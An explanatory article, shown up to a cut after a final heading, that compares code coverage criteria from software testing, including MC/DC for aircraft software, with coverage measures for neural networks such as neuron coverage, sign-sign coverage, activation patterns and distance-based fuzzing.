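# Code coverage and neural activation patterns: how far a trained network can be understood as a program with branches

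## What code coverage measures and how a neural network computes

Code coverage is the share of a program's statements, branches or paths that a set of tests has run. Software testers use it to find untested code. Since 2017 researchers have applied the idea to artificial neural networks, the systems behind image recognisers and chatbots, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In the analogy, a neuron corresponds to a statement, and its switching on or off corresponds to a branch. The on/off record of all the neurons for one input corresponds to the path a program takes on that input. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have used the same idea to look for parts of a model that training never exercised.

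A measure that testers borrow from ordinary software brings its weaknesses along, and in ordinary software people have at least studied those weaknesses.

### Statements, branches and paths

The control flow of a program is which of its instructions run, and in what order, for a given input. The function below takes three numbers and returns a single number. Its two if-statements come from *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* by Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), a NASA guide for people who write or check aircraft software.

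```
function f(x, y, z)
1   if x > 1 and y = 0
2       set z to z / x
3   if z = 2 or y > 1
4       set z to z + 1
5   return z
```

A control-flow graph has a point for each instruction in a program and an arrow for each step the computer might take next. Line 1 leads to line 2 if its condition holds and to line 3 if it does not. Line 2 leads only to line 3. Line 3 leads to line 4 or line 5, and line 4 leads to line 5, where the function ends. Lines 1 and 3 are branches, points where a condition decides which instructions run next. An execution path is one complete route from line 1 to line 5. This function has four, because the computer may run or skip line 2 and may run or skip line 4.

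In a test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4, the condition on line 1 is true, so z becomes 2. The condition on line 3 is then also true, and the function returns 3. In a test with x = 1, y = 1 and z = 5, the function skips both indented lines and returns 5.

| Tests (x, y, z) | Statement coverage | Branch coverage | Path coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 4) | 5 of 5 lines | 2 of 4 outcomes | 1 of 4 paths |
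| (1, 1, 5) | 3 of 5 lines | 2 of 4 outcomes | 1 of 4 paths |
| both | 5 of 5 lines | 4 of 4 outcomes | 2 of 4 paths |

So one test is enough to run every statement, two to take every branch both ways, and four to follow every path. Thirty independent if-statements in a row make 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion, though two well-chosen tests might still take every branch both ways. Each extra iteration of a loop also adds another path, so most real programs can't be tested on every path.

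### MC/DC and aircraft software

Suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and" in line 1. Both tests would still pass and achieve full branch coverage, because "and" and "or" give the same result when both halves of the condition are true, as with (2, 0, 4), or both false, as with (1, 1, 5).

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is a coverage criterion (a rule stating what a set of tests must exercise) that would have required a better test. It distinguishes a decision, such as the whole of "x > 1 and y = 0", from the conditions inside it, "x > 1" and "y = 0". The tests must use every point of entry and exit in the program and make every decision and every condition come out both true and false. They must also show, for each condition, that changing it alone can change the decision. Line 1 needs three tests: both conditions true, only "x > 1" true, and only "y = 0" true. For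 the input (2, 1, 6), which makes only "x > 1" true, the correct function returns 6, but the mistyped one divides and returns 3.

Aviation authorities judge airborne software against DO-178B or, now, its successor DO-178C, which grades software by how much harm a failure could do. According to Hayhurst and colleagues, DO-178B calls for statement coverage at levels A to C, decision coverage (roughly, branch coverage) at levels A and B, and MC/DC only at level A, which covers software whose failure could keep an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. DO-178C keeps MC/DC, as Sun, Huang and colleagues note in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*. It is nearly right to say, as people usually do, that the standard "requires" MC/DC. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) says that American developers should satisfy every objective for their software's level. Its European counterpart,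 EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), describes the standard as one acceptable means of compliance and lets developers propose another that is equally safe.

MC/DC is chosen partly because it can require far fewer tests than checking every combination of conditions. Testing every combination would be safest, but a decision with n inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC generally needs a minimum of n + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of roughly 20,000 logical expressions in five pieces of level A equipment, more than 16,000 had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At a hundred tests a second, testing all the combinations of 36 inputs would take almost 22 years, whereas MC/DC could be achieved with 37 tests.

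The authorities also worry about code that no requirement calls for. Aviation engineers write their tests from the requirements, so such code may never run in any test, and measuring coverage afterwards exposes it. For the same reason, Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure and not a method of testing. An engineer who writes tests by reading the code will tend to treat whatever the code does as correct, and will not notice a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement. The coverage figure will not reveal the omission either, because missing code does not lower it.

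Some in the industry have long complained that MC/DC is expensive and finds little. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, tested this complaint on about 6,000 lines of C that control the orientation of a scientific satellite. They tested the software against its specification, measured MC/DC, and wrote more tests for what the first ones had missed. Most of the unexercised code handled errors such as a failed sensor. One gap led them to a mistake involving a variable that records whether the satellite's solar paddles are out. The variable had once held 0 or 1 and later held a four-bit code, one bit per paddle, but the programmers had left an old comparison with 1 in place. As a result, the software used the wrong figures for the satellite's inertia when all the paddles were out. The effect was too small for anyone to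 notice in the earlier simulations. The coverage work took about 40 per cent of all testing time. Dupuy and Leveson stress that they studied only one program, though few companies publish anything comparable.

### From running a fault to seeing it

Coverage supports one firm inference. If no test ran a line, no test can have caught a fault in that line, where a fault is a defect in the code itself, as distinct from the wrong output it causes. The reverse inference fails, and Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, lay out why. Three things must happen in sequence before a fault produces a wrong output:

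1. An input makes the computer run the faulty code.
2. Running it corrupts the state of the program, meaning the values it holds at that moment.
3. The corruption carries through to the output.

Coverage bears only on the first step, reaching the fault. An example from Praphamontripong's course slides *Faults, Errors, Failures* (2026) shows that a test can run faulty code and still pass. A function should count the zeros in a list, but its loop starts at the second entry instead of the first. Given the list 4, 6, 0, the loop counter holds a wrong value, but the function correctly returns 1 because the skipped entry is not a zero. This test also runs every statement in the function and takes both outcomes of both its decisions. Given 0, 4, 6, the function returns 0 instead of 1, and the fault shows. Praphamontripong adds a fourth condition, often less trivial than it sounds, that the tester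 must look at the part of the output that is wrong.

Voas and Miller proposed estimating each step separately. For the first, they run the program on random inputs and count how often a given line runs. For the second, they alter the line and count how often the program's state changes. If the line runs 1,000 times and the altered version leaves a different state 345 times, the estimate is 0.345. For the third, they overwrite a value while the program is running and count how often the output changes. The output changes less often when an operation maps many possible inputs to few outputs. Their example is the remainder after dividing a large number by a small one, since many different wrong numbers leave the same remainder.

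### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Experiments can measure how often the second and third steps fail in practice. The best-known large study is *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* by Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014). They took five Java programs of between 80,000 and 724,000 lines, each with hundreds or thousands of tests written by its developers. For each program, they drew 1,000 random test suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, as far as the number of available tests allowed, which gave 31,000 suites in total. They then used a tool to make thousands of faulty copies of each program, called mutants, through small changes such as reversing a condition. Each suite's score was the share of mutants on which at least one of its tests failed.

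Across suites of all sizes, the rank correlation between coverage and score was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means that the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. But large suites have both more coverage and more chances to catch a mutant, so suite size might be a confounder, a third quantity that drives the other two. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of equal size, the correlation always fell. It dropped from above 0.8 to essentially zero for Joda Time, a library for handling dates, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted the score no better than statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps to find under-tested code but is a poor target, and they doubted that the MC/DC rule for aircraft is worth its cost.

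That doubt goes further than their data support. They measured a criterion related to MC/DC on open-source Java programs, and their random test suites seldom reached very high coverage, the only level at which several earlier studies had found the benefit.

Six years later, Holmes and seven other researchers rejected the method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They argue that suite size is not a confounder. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or pin down a bug, not to reach a certain number of tests, and coverage and size grow together as a result. When two quantities are this closely linked, holding one fixed weakens the other's correlation with anything else, and the weakening does not show which of the two is responsible. They also object that when the outcome is yes or no (did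 this suite catch this fault?), the usual correlation with a normally distributed score cannot exceed about 0.8, and if nine suites in ten catch the fault, the limit is 0.58. This second objection applies more to later studies of single real faults than to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of mutants a suite detected.

Chen and colleagues ran their own experiment on 231 real faults from Java projects. For each fault, they built a hundred test suites by picking tests at random and keeping only those that added coverage, then compared these suites with random ones of the same size. The suites chosen by coverage were more likely to catch the fault. Once a suite reached full coverage, coverage was no help in choosing more tests, and cutting a suite down to the few tests that preserve full coverage made it considerably worse at detecting faults.

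The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Among random test suites of equal size, coverage only weakly predicts which will catch more faults. But a tester deciding which test to add next still does better to target code that has not run than to choose at random.

### How a neural network computes

Code coverage is nearly worthless for a program with no ifs or loops, because any input runs all of the code. Voas and Miller point out that such a program is the easiest to cover, yet its faults may be less likely to show up in testing than those of a program full of branches. The code that runs a typical neural network has almost no branches that depend on the input, and Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, observe that its control flow does not represent what the network has learned. A useful coverage measure for a network therefore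 has to count something other than lines of code, such as neurons, as neuron coverage does.

A neuron is one unit of a network. It takes some numbers v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the products together with a constant called the bias:

u = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The neuron then applies an activation function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs max(0, u), where u is the sum. It leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns anything else into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous one as its inputs. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A network that sorts inputs into classes picks the class with the largest output.

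Sun and colleagues work through a small network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and biases of zero. The neurons in the first hidden layer weight the inputs by (4, 1), (0, −2) and (−1, 1). For the input (0, 1), their sums are 1, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 1. The first neuron in the next layer has weights 2, −7 and 1, so its sum is 2·1 − 7·0 + 1·1 = 3. The other two sums are −2 and 8, so after ReLU the layer outputs 3, 0 and 8.

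In a working network, a training program sets the weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. The program starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, and computes a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process with more examples, often many millions of times. Training changes only the weights and biases, not the arithmetic the network performs.

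Networks that handle text add an operation called attention. For each word, attention calculates how much information to take from each of the other words, then combines that information in those proportions. A transformer, the design used in today's language models, stacks many blocks that each combine attention with a small layered network like the one above.

In a ReLU network a neuron is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern for an input is the record of which hidden neurons are on and which are off. Here are the sums in the small network for three inputs, with the pattern each one produces:

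| Input | Sums, first hidden layer | Sums, second hidden layer | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1, −2, 1 | 3, −2, 8 | on off on, on off on |
| (0.1, 1) | 1.4, −2, 0.9 | 3.7, −0.3, 6.7 | on off on, on off on |
| (0, −1) | −1, 2, −1 | −14, 12, 8 | off on off, off on on |

An activation region is the set of all inputs that share a pattern. The inputs (0, 1) and (0.1, 1) lie in the same region even though the last hidden neuron outputs 8 for the first and 6.7 for the second. It also outputs 8 for (0, −1), which lies in a different region.

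## The proposed correspondence between code and neurons

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) were the first to measure coverage in neurons instead of lines of code. They introduce the idea with a figure comparing a short program with a small network. The program fails only when its input is 0xdeadbeef, so a tester drawing random 32-bit numbers would run the faulty code about once in 4.3 billion tries. The network classifies pictures as cars or faces. Pei and colleagues label its neurons with what each one detects, such as "Nose" or "Red", and imagine that the network mistakes a picture for a car when both of those neurons are strongly active. A photograph of a clown would trigger this mistake, but few test sets contain one.

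In this comparison, a neuron corresponds to a statement in a program. It takes the outputs of earlier neurons, transforms them and passes on the result. Pei and colleagues concede that networks "do not have explicit branches" and use a neuron's influence on later neurons as a substitute. The lower a neuron's output, the less it affects those neurons, and an output of zero has no effect. A neuron with zero output therefore resembles a statement that the program skipped, although the computer still carries out the neuron's arithmetic.

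Ordinary code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of fifteen networks, built for tasks including reading digits, steering a car and spotting malware. The ten inputs always ran every line of the Python code, but they never activated more than 33.1 per cent of the neurons. In ResNet-50, an image recogniser with 94,059 neurons, they activated 0.3 per cent. Odena and Goodfellow point out in *TensorFuzz* (2018) that many branches in such code depend on the sizes of the network's matrices, not on the input.

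It is harder to show that neurons are a better thing to count. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of images in LeNet-5, a digit recogniser with 268 neurons, of which about 84 were active for a typical image. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 46. They conclude that the active neurons reflect the rules the network applies. Pixel similarity could also explain these numbers, since two pictures of a 4 share more pixels than a 4 and an 8 do, and similar inputs tend to produce similar activations. Two random sets of 84 neurons out of 268 would share only about 26, so the overlap of 46 between different digits means that many neurons must be active for most digits.

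The DeepXplore tool takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an input step by step. Each step pushes one network away from the answer the others give and raises the output of some neuron that has not yet been active. When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the image. To test the effect of the second goal, Pei and colleagues ran the tool on 2,000 handwritten digits, three times with the goal and three times without it. With the goal, the tool found 10 to 14 per cent fewer disagreements, but the altered images lay 7 to 30 per cent farther from the originals. Pei and colleagues call this greater diversity, although distance from the originals does not measure how much the failures differ from one another.

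In the red-nose example, a red car activates "Red" and an ordinary face activates "Nose", so two everyday pictures cover both neurons without testing the combination that causes the failure. Several later criteria are based on combinations of neurons for this sort of reason.

### Single neurons

A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output is enough to tell the main criteria apart:

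```
h1 = ReLU(x)
h2 = ReLU(y)
h3 = ReLU(1 - x - y)
output = h1 + h2 - 2*h3
```

The sign of the final output determines the class. For the input (0.25, 0.25), the hidden neurons output 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the final output is −0.5.

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons with output > t on some test) / (number of neurons)

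The formula printed in *DeepXplore* says "for all" tests, but the text clearly means at least one. With t = 0, the single test (0.25, 0.25) gives full neuron coverage. Most researchers describe neuron coverage as a counterpart of statement coverage. The comparison is apt because neuron coverage never requires a neuron to be off. A counterpart of branch coverage would require each neuron to be on for one test and off for another.

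At a threshold of zero, neuron coverage in a ReLU network supports an inference similar to the one firm inference that code coverage allows. If a neuron outputs zero on every test, its outgoing weights are always multiplied by zero, so none of the tests can reveal an error in those weights. The inference does not extend to the neuron's incoming weights, because an error there may be why the neuron stayed off. It also fails at higher thresholds. A neuron that outputs 0.7 on every test counts as uncovered when t = 0.75, even though it has affected every result.

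Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 for their main comparison. Where the layers of a network produced outputs in different ranges, they first rescaled each layer so that its lowest output became 0 and its highest became 1. Rescaling turns the outputs 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 into 0, 0 and 1, so with a threshold of 0, the same test covers one neuron instead of three. After rescaling, the most active neuron in a layer also counts as covered however weakly it responds. The finding that ten inputs run all the code is therefore solid, but the figure of under 34 per cent for their neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold and the rescaling. Odena and Goodfellow cite a much higher figure from another test, in which 25 random images of digits gave a digit recogniser close to 100 per cent neuron coverage.

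### Ranges and rankings

An on/off threshold ignores most of what a neuron does. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer criteria, based on the idea that a coverage criterion divides all possible inputs into groups, with inputs in the same group putting the software into roughly the same internal state. A hundred tests from different groups should then reach more states and expose more kinds of fault than a hundred tests from one group.

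To divide the inputs to a network, they first run the training data and record the lowest and highest output of every neuron. Three criteria use these limits:

- *k-multisection coverage* cuts each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts the sections that some test reaches, as a share of k times the number of neurons.
- *Boundary coverage* counts how many neurons some test drives above their highest training output, and how many below their lowest, as a share of twice the number of neurons.
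- *Strong activation coverage* counts only the upper limits.

None of these is based on a particular code coverage criterion. The closest practice in ordinary software testing is testing a variable at typical values and then at extreme ones.

A single test puts each neuron's output in only one section, so almost all single tests get the same k-multisection score, as *DeepGini* (2019), a paper on deciding which tests to label first, points out. With k = 10,000, one of the settings Ma and colleagues tried, full coverage takes at least 10,000 tests. Full boundary coverage can be impossible in ReLU networks. If training data ever switched a neuron off, its lowest recorded output is zero, and no input can produce an output below that. The lower of the neuron's two boundary regions is then unreachable unless the tester measures the neuron's sum before ReLU.

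Two more criteria from Ma and colleagues rank the neurons in each layer by activity. *Top-k coverage* is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. *Top-k patterns* counts the different combinations of top-k neurons, taken across all layers at once, that the tests produce. It does respond to combinations, but it soon stops distinguishing one set of tests from another. In the smallest digit recogniser, 10,000 test images produced 76 patterns with k = 1. In two large networks for recognising photographs, 5,000 test images produced 4,999 patterns, so nearly every image produced a new one.

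Different coverage criteria can produce very different results on the same tests. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, ran 10,000 standard test photographs through one image recogniser. Neuron coverage was 100 per cent with a threshold of 0, 99 per cent with 0.5 and 14 per cent with 0.75. Coverage of ten sections per neuron was almost 99 per cent. Boundary coverage was under 6 per cent because the test photographs resembled the training photographs. Usman and colleagues warn that covering a neuron once or twice may reveal little under any of these criteria, because every test exercises almost every neuron and behaviour changes with the neurons' values. Their tool therefore also reports how many tests covered each neuron.

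### Sign-sign coverage as a counterpart of MC/DC

MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. Sun and colleagues carried this over to networks by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. A pair of inputs achieves sign-sign coverage of a condition neuron and a decision neuron if three things hold:

1. The condition neuron switches on or off between the two inputs.
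2. No other neuron in the condition neuron's layer switches.
3. The decision neuron switches.

The definition of a sign-sign pair covers neurons with a ReLU. We can use it to test the three-neuron network if we extend it slightly and count the final output as on when it is positive. Moving the input from (0.25, 0.25) to (0.6, 0.6) switches off h3, leaves h1 and h2 on, and changes the output from −0.5 to 1.2. The two inputs are therefore a sign-sign pair for h3 and the output.

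The resemblance to MC/DC is loose. When a programmer holds every other condition in a decision fixed, only the remaining one could have changed the result. Here h1 and h2 stay on, but both grow from 0.25 to 0.6. The pair satisfies all three requirements, even though the output turns positive just after (1/3, 1/3) on the straight line between the two inputs, before h3 switches off at (0.5, 0.5).

Sun and colleagues recognised that a decision neuron can switch when none of its condition neurons does, and they defined three more criteria to catch the cases that sign-sign coverage misses. In *value-sign coverage*, the condition neurons change in value without switching, and the decision neuron switches. For example, when the input changes from (0.25, 0.25) to (0.4, 0.4), all three hidden neurons stay on, but the output goes from −0.5 to 0.4. In *sign-value coverage*, one condition neuron switches,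 and the decision neuron changes a lot in value without switching. In *value-value coverage*, neither switches but both change in value. The tester decides how big a change has to be. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's value to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage, and they describe these choices as experimental. All four criteria also allow a group of neurons in place of a single one.

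They rank criteria by whether full coverage on one guarantees full coverage on another. Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, because a decision neuron that switches between two inputs must be on for one of them. The reverse does not hold. For example, the single test (0.25, 0.25) turns on every neuron, but sign-sign coverage requires a pair of inputs.

### Activation patterns as execution paths

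The strongest on/off criterion is to cover every activation pattern, which Sun and colleagues compare to covering every path through a program. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) treats the activation pattern as the direct counterpart of the execution path and borrows a technique that software testers use to reach rare paths. Concolic testing (the name joins "concrete" and "symbolic") runs a program on an actual input, then records the conditions an input must meet to follow a different path. A constraint solver either finds such an input or shows that none exists.

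The technique suits ReLU networks because the network's arithmetic is linear once the activation pattern is fixed. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints, can then search the inputs with the chosen pattern for the one closest to an existing test. Suppose the existing test is (0.25, 0.25) and the goal is to switch off h3 alone. The new input must have x > 0, y > 0 and x + y ≥ 1. If distance is the larger of the changes in x and y, the closest such input is (0.5, 0.5).

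Three neurons that are each on or off have eight possible combinations on paper, but only seven can occur. For all three to be off, x and y would both have to be zero or less while their sum was at least 1. Programs have impossible paths too. If one branch requires x > 5 and a later one requires x < 3, and nothing changes x in between, no input will take both. For both networks and programs, a fair coverage figure excludes impossible cases from the total.

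| Tests (x, y) | Neuron coverage | Sign-sign coverage | Pattern coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25) | 3 of 3 neurons | 0 of 3 pairs | 1 of 7 patterns |
| (0.25, 0.25), (0.6, 0.6) | 3 of 3 neurons | 1 of 3 pairs | 2 of 7 patterns |
| (0.4, 0.4), (−0.1, 0.4), (0.4, −0.1), (−0.1, 1.2) | 3 of 3 neurons | 3 of 3 pairs | 4 of 7 patterns |

The last row has four tests, one more than the number of conditions, which is the usual minimum for MC/DC. Covering every pattern takes seven tests here and is infeasible in a network of practical size. Sun, Wu and colleagues therefore use their solver to reach only the patterns still needed to satisfy a weaker criterion, such as neuron coverage or sign-sign coverage.

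### Decision graphs

An activation pattern counts every neuron equally, whether or not it affected the answer. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) object in *NPC* that an increase in coverage based on such patterns can't be interpreted, because nobody knows how it relates to the way the network makes decisions. In a program, a path through the control-flow graph might correspond to logging in or rejecting a bad password. With their alternative, Neuron Path Coverage, they try to extract the same kind of graph from a trained network.

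The method begins with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for dividing up responsibility for an answer. It starts with the score the network gave to its chosen class and works backwards, sharing that score among the neurons of each layer according to how much they contributed. Xie and colleagues then build the graph in three steps:

1. For each training input, they take the most relevant neurons in every layer until those neurons account for a set share of the score, such as 80 per cent. These neurons form the input's critical decision path.
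2. They sort the training inputs by predicted class and split each class into a few clusters with similar paths. One cluster might hold yellow cats and another brown cats.
3. They merge the paths in each cluster, keeping the neurons that appear in most of them. The merged paths together make up the decision graph.

They also tested whether the paths matter. In one network trained on small colour photographs, the average path included 13 per cent of the neurons in each layer. Setting the output of those neurons to zero changed the prediction for every training image, while setting all the others to zero changed it for 1.5 per cent. The second result is stronger evidence, because removing important-looking neurons would damage almost any network, but keeping nearly all the predictions after removing 87 per cent of the neurons is unlikely to happen by chance. The separation was much less clear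 in a network trained on ten classes of larger photographs. There the paths included 41 to 66 per cent of each layer at the three lower settings, and zeroing the remaining neurons still changed 12 to 14 per cent of the predictions.

Xie and colleagues define two coverage measures on the graph, one for control flow and one for data flow. The control-flow measure compares a test input's path with each merged path for the predicted class. At each layer, the similarity is the number of neurons the two paths share divided by the number that appear in either. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into 200 equal buckets and count how many the tests fill across all classes, clusters and layers. The data-flow measure does the same with the distance between the test's activations and those of the most similar training input in each cluster.

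This differs from path coverage in software, where a program either follows a path or does not. A test of a network follows each merged path to some degree, and a high score requires tests at many degrees of similarity, including some that barely resemble any path in the graph. The word "path" also has a different meaning here. It refers to the part of the computation that an interpretation method identifies as important, rather than a sequence of steps that the computer carried out in place of others, because the network computes every neuron for every input.

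### Distance instead of counting

Odena and Goodfellow's tool, TensorFuzz, measures coverage by the distance between sets of activations instead of by counting discrete units. It adapts coverage-guided fuzzing, which has found many serious bugs in ordinary software. A fuzzer makes random changes to test inputs and keeps the ones that reach new coverage for further changes. Almost every input to a network produces a new set of activations, so counting each new set as new coverage would keep nearly every input and give the search no direction. TensorFuzz therefore keeps an input only if its activations differ by more than a chosen distance from the most similar set among the inputs already kept. Tracking only the last layer or the one before it is often enough.

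Comparing inputs by the distance between their activations can give the opposite result to comparing them by activation pattern. In the three-neuron network, (0.25, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.4) share an activation pattern, but their activations are 0.37 apart and the network puts them in different classes. The inputs (0.49, 0.49) and (0.51, 0.51) have different patterns, but their activations are only 0.03 apart and their outputs are 0.94 and 1.02. With a distance limit of 0.1, TensorFuzz would count the first pair as two distinct behaviours and the second pair as one, the reverse of what pattern coverage would count.

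Odena and Goodfellow made the change because they thought that a few examples could satisfy neuron coverage and boundary coverage too easily, and that the MC/DC family offered no obvious way to handle attention. In one trial they trained a digit recogniser with a deliberately careless loss formula. None of the standard digit images caused a numerical error, but TensorFuzz quickly found altered ones that did. This was an ordinary bug in code that somebody wrote, not something the network learned from its data.

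Researchers have continued to invent criteria of both kinds. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers published from late 2017 to early 2025. Of the criteria based on activity inside standard layered networks, about a third concern single neurons, slightly more concern paths across layers, and most of the rest concern whole layers. One whole-layer criterion, NeuraL Coverage, measures how the activations in a layer vary together. Surprise coverage measures, like TensorFuzz, depend on distance, but they compare each test with the training data and aim for tests at many different levels of unfamiliarity.

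### What the analogy predicts

If neurons correspond to code in more than name, several predictions about trained networks should hold, but some could hold while others fail. For example, tests with high coverage might find more errors even if no neuron acts as a branch, simply because varied inputs both raise coverage and expose more errors.

1. **Switching marks a choice.** When a neuron switches on or off, the network should begin to treat the input in a noticeably different way, as a program does on the two sides of an if-statement.
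2. **Patterns sort inputs into meaningful cases.** Inputs with the same activation pattern should go through the same computation, and different patterns should correspond to different kinds of input or different reasons for an answer.
3. **Higher coverage finds more errors.** Guo and colleagues identify this as the assumption behind using coverage to generate tests. Ma and colleagues put it cautiously, as a potentially higher chance of detecting defects.
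4. **Unexercised parts can hide faults.** Some mistakes should sit in parts of the network that ordinary inputs never reach, like the code behind 0xdeadbeef.
5. **Neurons are the right units to count.** Pei and colleagues rely on the idea that each neuron tends to extract its own feature of the input without help from the others. In a footnote to the red-nose figure, they admit that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular object or property.

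## Whether a neuron switching on or off is a branch

A commenter on an internet forum wanted to use fuzzing to find strange behaviour in language models but saw a problem. Fuzzers depend on coverage, and a network uses practically every weight once for each token (a word or piece of a word that the model handles as a unit). Another commenter replied that each ReLU is a branch, so a fuzzer could aim to cover the ReLUs. Both are right, because the computer runs practically the same instructions whatever the input, but a ReLU that is off stops its neuron's result from affecting the answer.

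### Jumps and selections

A program can act on a condition in two ways. A jump changes which instruction runs next, so the computer never runs the code it jumps over. A selection computes everything, then keeps one result and discards the rest. Here is ReLU written each way:

```
function relu_jump(x)
1   set y to 0
2   if x > 0
3       set y to x
4   return y

function relu_select(x)
1   set y to max(0, x)
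2   return y
```

Both functions return the same number for every input. Full branch coverage of relu_jump requires two tests, such as x = 3 and x = −3. The other function has no branches, so a single test covers it. If the programmer had typed 1 instead of 0 in both functions, the test x = 3 would still pass for both, but the coverage report would show an untested branch only in relu_jump.

Ordinary programs can lose their branches too, when a compiler translates source code into machine instructions. The manual for GCC, a widely used compiler, describes a four-line if-statement that sets c to 1 when two numbers differ and to 0 otherwise. On some machines, GCC turns all four lines into one instruction. The coverage report in the manual's example then shows that every line ran 100 times, but not how often the result was 0. LLVM, another compiler, has a "select" instruction that chooses a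 value without branching, according to *select.ll*, one of its test files. Another part of LLVM, *SelectOptimize.cpp*, converts selections into branches where a benefit is expected. So a compiler can add or remove a branch without changing what the program computes.

Aviation authorities had to settle a similar question for MC/DC, whether a decision needs a jump. Rapita Systems' *CAST-10 "Literal" Interpretation of Decision Coverage Increases Rigor of Testing Requirements* (2015) lists three readings from the authorities' position paper. Any true-or-false expression is a decision under the literal reading, but only a branch is under the relaxed one. The third applies the literal reading to MC/DC and the relaxed one to branch coverage. If a programmer writes ReLU as x multiplied by (x > 0), where the comparison gives 1 or 0, the literal reading requires tests on both sides of zero even though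 the computer never jumps.

Both tests are worth having for a ReLU because a neuron that is off, like skipped code, has no effect on anything downstream. In the three-neuron network, the input (0.6, 0.6) switches h3 off, and the output stays at 1.2 even if someone deletes h3 or changes its outgoing weight from −2 to 200.

A ReLU is a much less abrupt branch than most if-statements. The two sides of an if-statement can do unrelated things, so the result may jump when the condition flips, whereas a ReLU's two sides agree at zero, so a neuron that has only just switched on contributes almost nothing. Crossing zero does change how the output responds to further changes in the input.

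### Smooth and gated neurons

Most current language models use smoother activation functions. GELU multiplies the neuron's sum z by the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. SiLU multiplies z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

| Sum z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.76 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| −1.28 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.28 |
| −5 | 0 | −0.000001 | −0.03 |

Neither function has a point where the neuron switches off. A slightly negative sum produces a negative output, which shifts the result in the opposite direction from a positive output. A very negative sum produces an output close to zero, which has almost no effect.

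Many models also give each neuron a gate. Farazi, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Kolpona*, write out what such a neuron, known as a SwiGLU neuron, adds to the model's running result:

contribution = u · SiLU(g · x) · (p · x)

Here x is the list of numbers entering the layer, and g, p and u are lists of weights. The sum g · x determines how far the gate opens, p · x is the quantity that passes through it, and u spreads the product over the layer's outputs. If u is the single number 1, a neuron with a gate sum of 2 and p · x = 1 contributes 1.76, and a neuron with a gate sum of −1.28 and p · x = 10 contributes −2.8. The second neuron has the larger effect, even though it counts as off when judged by the sign of its gate sum.

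A gate can still behave almost like a branch. Farazi and colleagues prove that when the gate sum is −τ or lower, for any τ of at least 1, the size of the contribution is at most τe^(−τ) multiplied by the sizes of p · x and u. At τ = 10 the factor is about 0.0005. They used this result to hand-write neurons in Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model that they used to design circuits. Each neuron's gate opens where the model tends to make a particular mistake, such as declaring the same port twice, and otherwise stays shut. Sixteen such neurons raised the share of benchmark tasks the model solved at the first attempt from 31.7 to 55.4 per cent. They discarded one early edit because its gate did not close firmly enough and the neuron affected every position in the text.

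These neurons behave like if-statements because their designers made them that way, and training doesn't necessarily produce gates that shut as firmly. But where a gate does shut, we can infer, as we do from code coverage, that the part that didn't run didn't affect the result. Farazi and colleagues show that if shut neurons change none of the model's tokens, an edit cannot change the success rate by more than the probability that some gate opens.

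For gated neurons, a tester would do better to count large contributions than positive signs. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025) similarly treat a neuron as active if its estimated contribution to the score of a token the model produces is in the top thousandth for its layer. As a check, they disabled the neurons that mattered for a set of questions, and accuracy fell much more than when they disabled neurons at random. The tester still has to choose the cut-off, whereas a ReLU's threshold of zero is built into the network.

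### Attention as weighted routing

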